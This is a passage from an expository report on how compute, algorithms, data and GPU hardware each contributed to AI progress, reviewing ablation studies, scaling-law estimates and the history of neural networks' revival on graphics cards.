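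| Modern part | Gain over the older part |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Newer way of marking the order of words | 1.44 |
| Newer response curve for the neurons | 1.17 |
| Newer schedule for the step size | less than 1.05 |

If the separate gains are multiplied together, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early Transformer, a modern Transformer should need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the two directly, it needed only 7.9 times less. Most of the shortfall came from the smaller improvements since 2017, which should have cut compute by a factor of 3.55 but cut it by only 1.33 when all were switched at once.

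Testing the parts of a modern network one at a time can exaggerate their value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original because the other parts don't suit it. The measurements are also imprecise. When the team used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the estimates changed from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9.

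### Why new designs and compute multiply each other

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes and fitted a scaling law to each design. As compute increased, the reducible error fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Because the LSTM's error falls more slowly, its disadvantage grows at lower error levels. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

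We can use the fitted curves to compare the LSTM with the 2017-style Transformer at two budgets that are a million times apart.

| Training compute | LSTM's reducible error | Transformer's reducible error | Compute the LSTM needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.36 | 2.82 | about 14 times as much |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.33 | 0.83 | about 1,300 times as much |

The Transformer's error is about half a point lower in both rows. Gaining that half point by adding compute is much harder when the error is already low, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 90 times larger in the second row. The error reductions from the new design and the larger computer add up, but the design's compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the computer.

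This makes it hard to divide the credit, as with the SAT solvers. Someone who switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 and then bought larger computers every year would see the gain over LSTMs keep growing without inventing anything else. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that such a series of models would appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but would show no gain compared with ordinary Transformers.

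They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla (better balance of model size and data) | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Both changes help more when more computing power is used. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

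"Everything else" includes a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took this figure from other studies and treated it as constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain also grows with compute, one estimating 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, the share that depends on scale is more than 88%.

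### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times as much compute would train a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a team led by Jordan Hoffmann corrected this advice. They found that model size and text should grow about equally, so in this example each would grow about 10 times. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained.

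Later researchers traced the error to three features of the 2020 experiments: they used small models, didn't count some of the weights, and had a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The mistake wasted little compute at the scale of those experiments. Assuming that the 2022 curves are correct, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the factor by which the mistake increases the compute needed. The factor is 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. They don't know how many developers followed the 2020 rule, so the 3.7 in their total is an upper estimate of how much compute the correction saved in practice.

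*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that finding the mistake required many expensive training runs, and that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter. More compute made the correction valuable and also made it possible to run the experiments that led to it.

The same may be true of new designs. Karpathy counts 64,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition, for LeCun's network to read one digit. If training on a digit takes three times as much work as reading it, the whole 1989 run used about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, or about 250,000 a second. The fitted curves of Gundlach and colleagues begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the Transformer's advantage is still modest. A single run of that size would have taken about 1,300 years at the 1989 speed, so someone who had thought of the Transformer then would have had little chance of discovering how good it was.

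Forethought argues that some later inventions were partly a result of more compute, because larger experiments made their advantages visible. In its example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that its inventor could hardly miss the improvement.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The total of 3,360 depends on extending the curves far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these curves had 29 million weights, and they used 40 tokens of text per weight. Training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger, so the total relies on extrapolating across almost five orders of magnitude from measurements that cover little more than one.

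Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the total a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues decreased or increased the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25%, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in both cases, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total itself.

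The figures also changed when the team revised the study. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, its own summary of the earlier version, attributes 91% of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount of computation it uses for 2025. According to Forethought, the total gain in that version was 21,400-fold. This is higher than the revised total of 3,360-fold partly because the earlier version used a later year and more computation. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated statistically for 2012 to 2023.

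It is also uncertain whether designs normally differ in their exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference between designs. Droppo and Elibol (2021), however, found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs on sound recordings. In the Gundlach team's own experiments, neither the 2017-style Transformer nor plain gradient descent had a clearly different exponent from the modern version. The large gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers rests mostly on a single flat curve for the LSTM.

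That curve may be flatter than it has to be. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM because a two-layer version did worse at every size they tried. But they found very little published work on training large LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers. Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap, which would mean that some of the Transformer's apparent advantage came from engineering experience rather than its design.

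### LSTMs rebuilt at full size

Two groups have trained descendants of the LSTM at sizes closer to those of commercial models. The original LSTM reads one token at a time, so it wastes most of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once, a problem that a FLOP count doesn't show.

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) avoids processing tokens one at a time by treating the network's memory after each token as an unknown in one large system of equations. The computer guesses all the unknowns at once, measures how far each guess is from satisfying its equation, and corrects them all together. Three rounds of correction were enough in the paper's experiments. Each round takes about log₂ L parallel steps for a text of L tokens, so three rounds take about 30 steps for 1,024 tokens, instead of 1,024 steps.

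The method ran up to 665 times faster than processing the tokens in order. Danieli and colleagues used it to train adapted LSTMs with 7 billion weights, which reached perplexities comparable to those of Transformers of similar size. But the method adds calculations that the original LSTM doesn't need, and to keep these manageable the team simplified how the memory units affect one another. So they rebuilt the LSTM with a new training method and a changed design, as well as far more compute.

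Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared the xLSTM with Transformers more directly. The xLSTM keeps a protected memory but restructures it so that training can run in parallel, and it alternates memory layers with the same kind of ordinary layers that Transformers have. The team analysed 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights. For the same number of FLOP, the xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer throughout the range. The upper limit was 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is beyond the 2023 figure that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation.

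In a Transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. The xLSTM's computation grows only in proportion to the length, and the compute it saves can be used for a larger model. Beck and colleagues have a stake in the result because one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, and he and two others work at NXAI, the company that released the project's code. They also compared the xLSTM with a fairly basic Transformer, without a mixture of experts.

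These experiments show that a network with an LSTM-like memory can keep up with Transformers when redesigned for parallel training. The step from LSTM to Transformer may therefore have had less to do with attention itself than with finding any design that could use a large parallel computer well. The experiments don't refute the flat curve for the older LSTM, because neither team trained an original LSTM at this scale.

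### New data and old models

Karpathy's digit reader improved with more training images, and language models have also gained from better text. The Transformer ablations didn't test this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) mixed and matched model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

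Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 model recipe gave a gain of 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 text was a much larger collection, and its makers had trained a program to pick out text that improved a model's performance.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect accounted for 88% of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlapped. Independent gains of 12.0 times and 3.7 times would multiply to about 44 times, but the combined rate Patel and Han report, 1.57 times per year, compounds to only about 15 times over six years. The Transformer ablations showed a similar shortfall.

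Both results come from small models, and Patel and Han warn that the balance may be different for large ones. A small model has little room to store useless text, so careful selection of training text helps it more. Many inventions in model design also mainly stop large training runs from failing, so they help little in runs too small to fail that way.

Training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000. Karpathy's project nanochat later reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that four factors, which multiply to 600, could explain the drop: cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning methods (5 times), fuller use of the chips (2.5 times) and better data (8 times). These factors are guesses by someone who admits to having no experience of training language models. Only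 the two prices are measured, and many other sets of factors would fit them equally well.

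## Statistical estimates of what computation and better algorithms each contributed

Experiments that swap old and new parts cover only systems that researchers can still run, at sizes they can afford. To cover longer periods, researchers collect published results for many systems from different years, along with the compute each one used. They fit a curve to estimate how performance rises with compute, then attribute the remaining improvement to better algorithms.

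Economists measure productivity in a similar way. If a country's output doubles while its extra workers and machines account for a 60% rise, the remaining factor is 2 / 1.6 = 1.25. Economists call this remainder productivity growth, or the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. Because it is whatever is left over, it includes everything they left out or mismeasured, not only better technology. In AI, the remainder includes better training data, careful debugging and lucky fixes as well as new algorithms, so this method can't separate later invention from engineering luck.

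The result also depends on how many rating points are attributed to compute. Suppose a chess program that examines a million positions per move is rated 2600, and ten years later another program examines ten million and is rated 2900. If ten times as much compute adds 200 Elo points, better algorithms added the other 100, but if it adds 280, they added only 20. Researchers can measure the effect of compute by running one program at several speeds or estimate it from the historical record, and the two methods can give very different answers.

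### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) fitted a straight line to historical data from each of five fields, relating performance to the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times as much compute | Variation explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1957–2019 | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
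| Go, since 1990 | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | error smaller by 0.30 to 0.36 °F | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each field, each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. The US weather agency needs about a thousand times as much to make a three-day temperature forecast one degree more accurate. Its error fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and its computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Steady progress of this kind requires computing power to keep growing exponentially.

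In chess, compute grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. At the fitted rate of 242 Elo points per order of magnitude, that growth would add about 34 points a year. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so compute seems to account for nine tenths of the progress. But Thompson and colleagues note in their conclusion that compute's share implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". For example, if a programmer invents a way to use a bigger memory, the resulting gain counts toward compute's share.

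The measure of compute in chess was the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends partly on software. Faster code raises that number even on the same computer.

The straightness of the historical line also suggests that some of the gain credited to compute came from better software. A single program gains less and less from faster machines. In the Houdini 3 tests, the gain fell from about 1,000 Elo points per tenfold increase in speed to about 260. If faster machines had caused all the improvement since 1957, the historical line should have flattened too. It probably stayed straight because programmers kept finding better ways to use the extra speed.

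Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. To check for this, Thompson and colleagues compared changes in compute and performance from one system to the next, instead of their levels. In Go, a tenfold increase in compute still added 209 points, but compute explained only 24% of the variation. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points and compute explained 3%. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day one still showed a statistically significant effect. The researchers point out that this is a strict test, because programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. The chess data may also be too irregular for it, since the typical error of that fit was 1,766 Elo points.

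The argument that more computing power caused the improvements rests mainly on experiments within each field. Weather forecasters, for instance, let a calculation run for two hours instead of one to find out whether a faster computer would help. Organisations have also paid hundreds of millions of dollars for faster computers. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't confirm the size of the effect in the table.

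One of Thompson and colleagues' own checks suggests that their protein figure of 6.7 points is too high. The volunteer computing project Rosetta@home gave the same folding program more compute, and they put the gain for the hardest proteins at 3% per tenfold increase. The coefficient in their table implies even less, 0.3 points out of 100. Two of the five systems behind the 6.7-point figure are versions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's neural network for predicting protein shapes, and they differed from earlier programs in much more than the compute they used.

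### A different division for the same game

Grace's (2013) report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, estimated that hardware supplied only about half of the progress in chess. She relied more on how programs' performance changed when they moved to faster machines. She subtracted hardware's estimated contribution from total progress and credited the rest to software.

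Top chess programs improved by around 50 Elo points a year for four decades. According to Grace's sources, doubling computing power adds roughly 30 to 60 points. If computers double in speed every 20 months, hardware contributed between 18 and 36 of those 50 points each year, or 36% to 72%. Grace's own estimate of hardware's share, "approximately half", is near the middle of this range, though she called the estimates very noisy.

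Grace also found that an earlier estimate gave hardware too much credit. Levy and Newborn had argued in 1991 that each ply of search was worth 200 Elo points, because the best programs had gained 200 points for every ply that faster hardware added between 1978 and 1989. She noted that this would mean chess software hardly improved in those eleven years.

Across her six areas, which also included Go, logic puzzles and factoring large numbers, improvements from algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms contributed between a third and a half of the total. The areas weren't a random sample, though, because people write about problems on which progress has been fast. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Collections that researchers had put together afterwards to illustrate progress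 suggested much faster improvement. In one, the time to solve a single problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001.

### The falling cost of a fixed result

Another approach is to choose a level of performance and measure how much compute later systems need to reach it. Because this keeps performance constant, researchers don't have to estimate how much extra compute improves it.

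*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much compute was needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Over the same years, Moore's law, the historical trend towards cheaper and denser chips, would have made computing about 11 times cheaper. Together, these reduce the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of 484.

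Even this estimate depends on the choice of baseline. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the images, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A fixed target also measures only the compute needed to match an old result, so it leaves out accuracy that AlexNet could not have reached with any affordable amount of compute.

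For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, combined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They extended the usual scaling law so that weights and text become more productive each year:

L = E + A/(N·p)^α + B/(D·q)^β

Here L is the loss, E its lowest possible value, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The factors p and q grow by a fixed percentage each year. If q doubles, a word of training text lowers the loss as much as two words did before.

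Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000-fold. That figure is less exact than it looks, because small differences in the rate compound into large differences in the total. Over eleven years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 700-fold, while halving every five months gives a gain of almost 90 million-fold.

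Even so, Ho's team concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) measured that growth in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Before 2010, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months, in line with Moore's law. Since the early 2010s it has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. In late 2015, companies also began training some models with 10 to 100 times more compute than the rest. Most of the acceleration came from people spending more money and using more chips at once, since computers did not suddenly improve that much faster in 2010.

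Compute that doubles every six months grows about 4-million-fold in eleven years. On a log scale, that growth accounts for about 60% of the combined gain, and the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms accounts for about 40%.

The growth appears to have continued, but the evidence is less direct. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a rate of four to five times a year since 2010 but warn that data on models released since 2024 are scarce. Spending is easier to follow. *Our latest work*, a list of publications by the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also pay for experiments and for answering customers' requests,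 so they don't show how large a single training run has become. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5.

### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues assumed in their formula that every laboratory had the same algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly bias the estimate, because laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their algorithms are.

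Suppose one company's algorithms need only a tenth as much text as its rival's, so it trains on a tenth as much, and the two models turn out equally good. A statistician who knows only the amounts of text and the results would conclude that ten times more text makes no difference. As models improve over the following years, the statistician would credit too little of the improvement to the extra text and too much to newer algorithms.

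Whitfill points to a sign that this may have happened. The exponent β for text is about 0.37 in controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress has β in its denominator, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is too large by the same factor.

He calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho's team attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be too low if the companies with the best algorithms have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when better algorithms went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and at 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5).

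A ninefold correction is probably too large. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce progress over the whole period from 22,000-fold to about threefold, but in small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. The statistical data don't rule out a smaller correction, though, and even halving the growth rate would reduce 22,000-fold to about 150-fold.

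### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimates also cover post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem solver. They differ from each other even more than the older estimates do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

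capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is the value of extra compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but not in method, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Matching that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much each year.

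The estimate depends on which model family they use as a reference. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 a year with Llama 2 and by a factor of 20 with Llama 3.1. Extra compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, and they don't know why. Including the uncertainty within each family, their estimates range from no progress to 50-fold progress a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with the least training compute. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This rate applies to matching a capability that already exists, which may be easier than reaching a new one.

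Such estimates can rest on very few models. Ho, who led both Ho et al. studies, gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

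In the same article, Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own earlier work. He still thinks severalfold progress a year is likely, because different methods support that estimate. His best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates gains of about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Ho's list gives that paper's estimate as threefold. The list also gives a much wider confidence interval for the 2024 study than the study originally reported, based on updated data.

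| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | prediction stage, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly the prediction stage | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | mostly the prediction stage | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho's personal best guess (2026) | all stages of training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
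| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The range in the last row belongs to a best guess of 20 times a year from the same analysis, as Ho reports it.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that agree much better: the eight-month halving time, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly gain calculated from the prices of open models. But these figures don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The halving time is for the computation needed to train a model, while prices depend on the cost of running one.

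Estimates differ partly because only some include the effect of data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress each year would make its methods about a million times more efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone produced such a gain, since the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the rest came from better training data and from designs whose advantage grows with scale, though he isn't sure that these add up to the full gain.

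### Compute that ends up in the remainder

Some of the gains that these estimates attribute to algorithms came from compute that researchers didn't count. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so the result looks like a more than 30-fold gain, even though BERT had to be trained first.

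A larger omission is the compute used for experiments, because the statistical studies count only the final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If a long series of experiments leads to a better design, the data leave out the compute those experiments used, and the improvement is counted as algorithmic progress. By 2026, researchers were also using compute to automate some of their own work. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running AI models that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

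A design that works better at larger scale causes a further problem, even when the accounts are complete. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by training compute, T, to get capability. Cunningham and colleagues replace it in an appendix with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, good algorithms are useless until there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose algorithm quality, A, stays at 1,000. With 10 units of compute, capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and with 100 units it is 100 × 100 = 10,000. A researcher using the usual model would divide capability by compute to estimate algorithm quality, getting 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. This looks like tenfold algorithmic progress, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

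Real designs are less extreme, but the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM has the same effect. The size of the effect depends on which old design a researcher compares with the new one and at what scale.

### If compute had grown more slowly

The statistical studies support a rough division of credit between computing power and better algorithms for particular tasks and periods. Faster machines probably accounted for about half of the progress in chess, perhaps more, and somewhat more than half of the progress in language models between 2012 and 2023. The language-model data begin in 2012, so the estimates don't extend back to the perceptron.

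The estimates also don't show how good language models would be if compute had stopped growing in 2012. Removing compute's 60% would leave the other 40% only if researchers had still found the same algorithms and those algorithms had been just as useful on small machines. If the algorithms need large machines to work well, or if researchers needed large experiments to find them, less than 40% would remain.

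More than 40% might remain if researchers had looked for different algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that today's algorithms may suit large-scale training because developers were scaling up. A company that expects ten times as much compute in two years has good reason to look for designs that will use it well. If it expected no increase, it would have little reason to look for them and no way to test them. It might instead work on getting more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for inventors' tendency to work on whatever their circumstances make valuable.

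Researchers can't tell from the historical record which effect is stronger, because it contains no long pause in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of the effects of a slowdown depends on their assumption that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for events that changed a laboratory's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, to measure how far one can replace the other, though they admit this would be expensive. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu had already tried to answer the same question using changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

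## How graphics chips, labelled images and training fixes revived neural networks

Statistical estimates lump debugging and lucky fixes together, so we can see them only in the histories of particular projects. The best-documented case is the revival of neural networks between the 1990s and 2017.

In the mid-1990s banks were already using LeCun's networks to process cheques. At one point one of his systems read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But neural networks did badly on larger and more complex pictures, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points, and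 many of the people who made that possible had been working on something else.

### Why a chip for games suits a neural network

Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another's outputs, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can compute all their weighted sums at once. For a batch of examples, this is a matrix multiplication. One table holds the inputs, with a row for each example, and another holds the weights, with a column for each neuron. If an example has inputs 1 and 2 and a neuron has weights 3 and 4, their entry in the product is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Backpropagation also consists mostly of matrix multiplications.

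Drawing a video game is a similar problem. A graphics processing unit (GPU) computes the colour of about a million pixels dozens of times a second, running the same short program for many of the pixels. Its designers therefore use most of the chip for simple arithmetic units, leaving less room for the circuits that help an ordinary processor store recent data and decide what to do next.

The arithmetic units are useful only if data reach them fast enough. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008, could do about 900 billion FLOP per second, but its main memory delivered about 100 billion bytes per second. To keep all its units busy, the card had to do about nine FLOP for every byte it fetched. A weight takes up four bytes, and a single example uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is half a FLOP per byte. With a batch of 192 examples, the card can use each weight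 192 times per fetch, which raises the figure to 96 FLOP per byte.

Convolutional networks reuse their weights even when processing a single picture, because they apply the same small filter across all of it. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006) turned this filtering into an ordinary matrix multiplication by copying each patch of the picture into its own row of a table, which let programmers use existing fast matrix routines. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014) still described the technique as popular.

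### CUDA and the first large speed-ups

The 2006 work also included a version for graphics cards, which were then hard to program. Until 2007, Cireşan and colleagues recall, programmers had to translate every calculation into drawing operations. Nvidia removed this obstacle with CUDA, a system for writing ordinary programs that run on its graphics chips.

NVIDIA (2006) announced CUDA on 8 November 2006 and listed product design, data analysis, technical computing and game physics as uses. It quoted customers who worked on electromagnetic simulation and on seismic surveys for oil and gas. It didn't mention neural networks. The first cards that could run CUDA cost $599 and $449, and the company aimed them at "hardcore gamers", according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006).

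Accounts differ on where the idea for CUDA came from. According to IEEE Spectrum, Nvidia created it after noticing that researchers were using graphics chips for other work, such as training neural networks. Understanding AI credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying he hoped to sell to scientists and wasn't thinking specifically about AI. These accounts could both be partly right. BetaNews' *nVidia DirectX 10 Graphics Cards Do CPU Work* (2006) reported that laboratories and hobbyists were already running number crunching and statistics on graphics chips. That supports the claim that Nvidia followed its users, but not the claim that neural networks were the reason.

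CUDA was not an immediate success. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on a GTX 280 graphics card and on the two-core processor of the same computer. Moving data onto the card was slow. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, and they estimated that only 0.5% of this was calculation. That estimate is too low, since the two billion floating-point operations would have taken the card at least two milliseconds, but moving data did take most of the time. They therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent the examples over in large blocks.

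| Weights in the layer | Processor, seconds per million examples | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 | 39 | 12.9 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 37 million | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 45 million | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the larger speed-ups to large matrices, which give the card more work to do in parallel. But their timings suggest that most of the increase from a 16-fold to a 68-fold speed-up came from the processor taking longer per weight on the larger network. Between the networks with 4.2 million and 37 million weights, the card's time per million weights fell only from 44 to 37 seconds, while the processor's rose from about 710 to 2,540. A better program for the processor might have narrowed the gap.

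The speed-up was only about tenfold for networks in which each neuron took input from a small patch of the picture and had its own weights, because these needed many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. Even so, the card cut training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The published networks of this type in Raina and colleagues' list had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights.

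These were deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from pictures without labels. The networks that soon won the contests used labels and plain backpropagation, so the Stanford group had found the right hardware but was using it for a method that others later dropped. Andrew Ng, who led the group, recalls in *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* that using GPUs for AI was controversial then. Around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, another leading neural-network researcher, advised him to invent algorithms instead of relying on scale. Hinton's group trained a speech recogniser with CUDA in 2009. Hinton told a conference that machine-learning researchers should buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, which the company refused to give him.

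### The contest winners of 2011

Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland was training convolutional networks on gaming graphics cards. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported a speed-up of 10 to 60 times over an ordinary processor. For a very large network, one pass through the training pictures took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours. Replacing a GTX 285 card with the newer GTX 480 made the program two to three times faster.

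They used some of this speed to train larger networks, but the extra size reduced errors less than randomly shifting the training pictures did. On CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 5% cut the error rate from 28.9% to 20.3% and made each pass through the training data about a fifth longer. Tripling the number of filters per layer then cut the error rate only to 19.5%, and each pass took almost five times as long.

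Speed also let them repeat experiments. They trained their best design on a collection of toy photographs 100 times, each from different random starting weights, and error rates ranged from 1.7% to 3.7%. This took about 12 days on the cards. At a sixtieth of the speed, it would have taken about two years. A group that had time for only one run might have drawn the wrong conclusion from a lucky or unlucky start.

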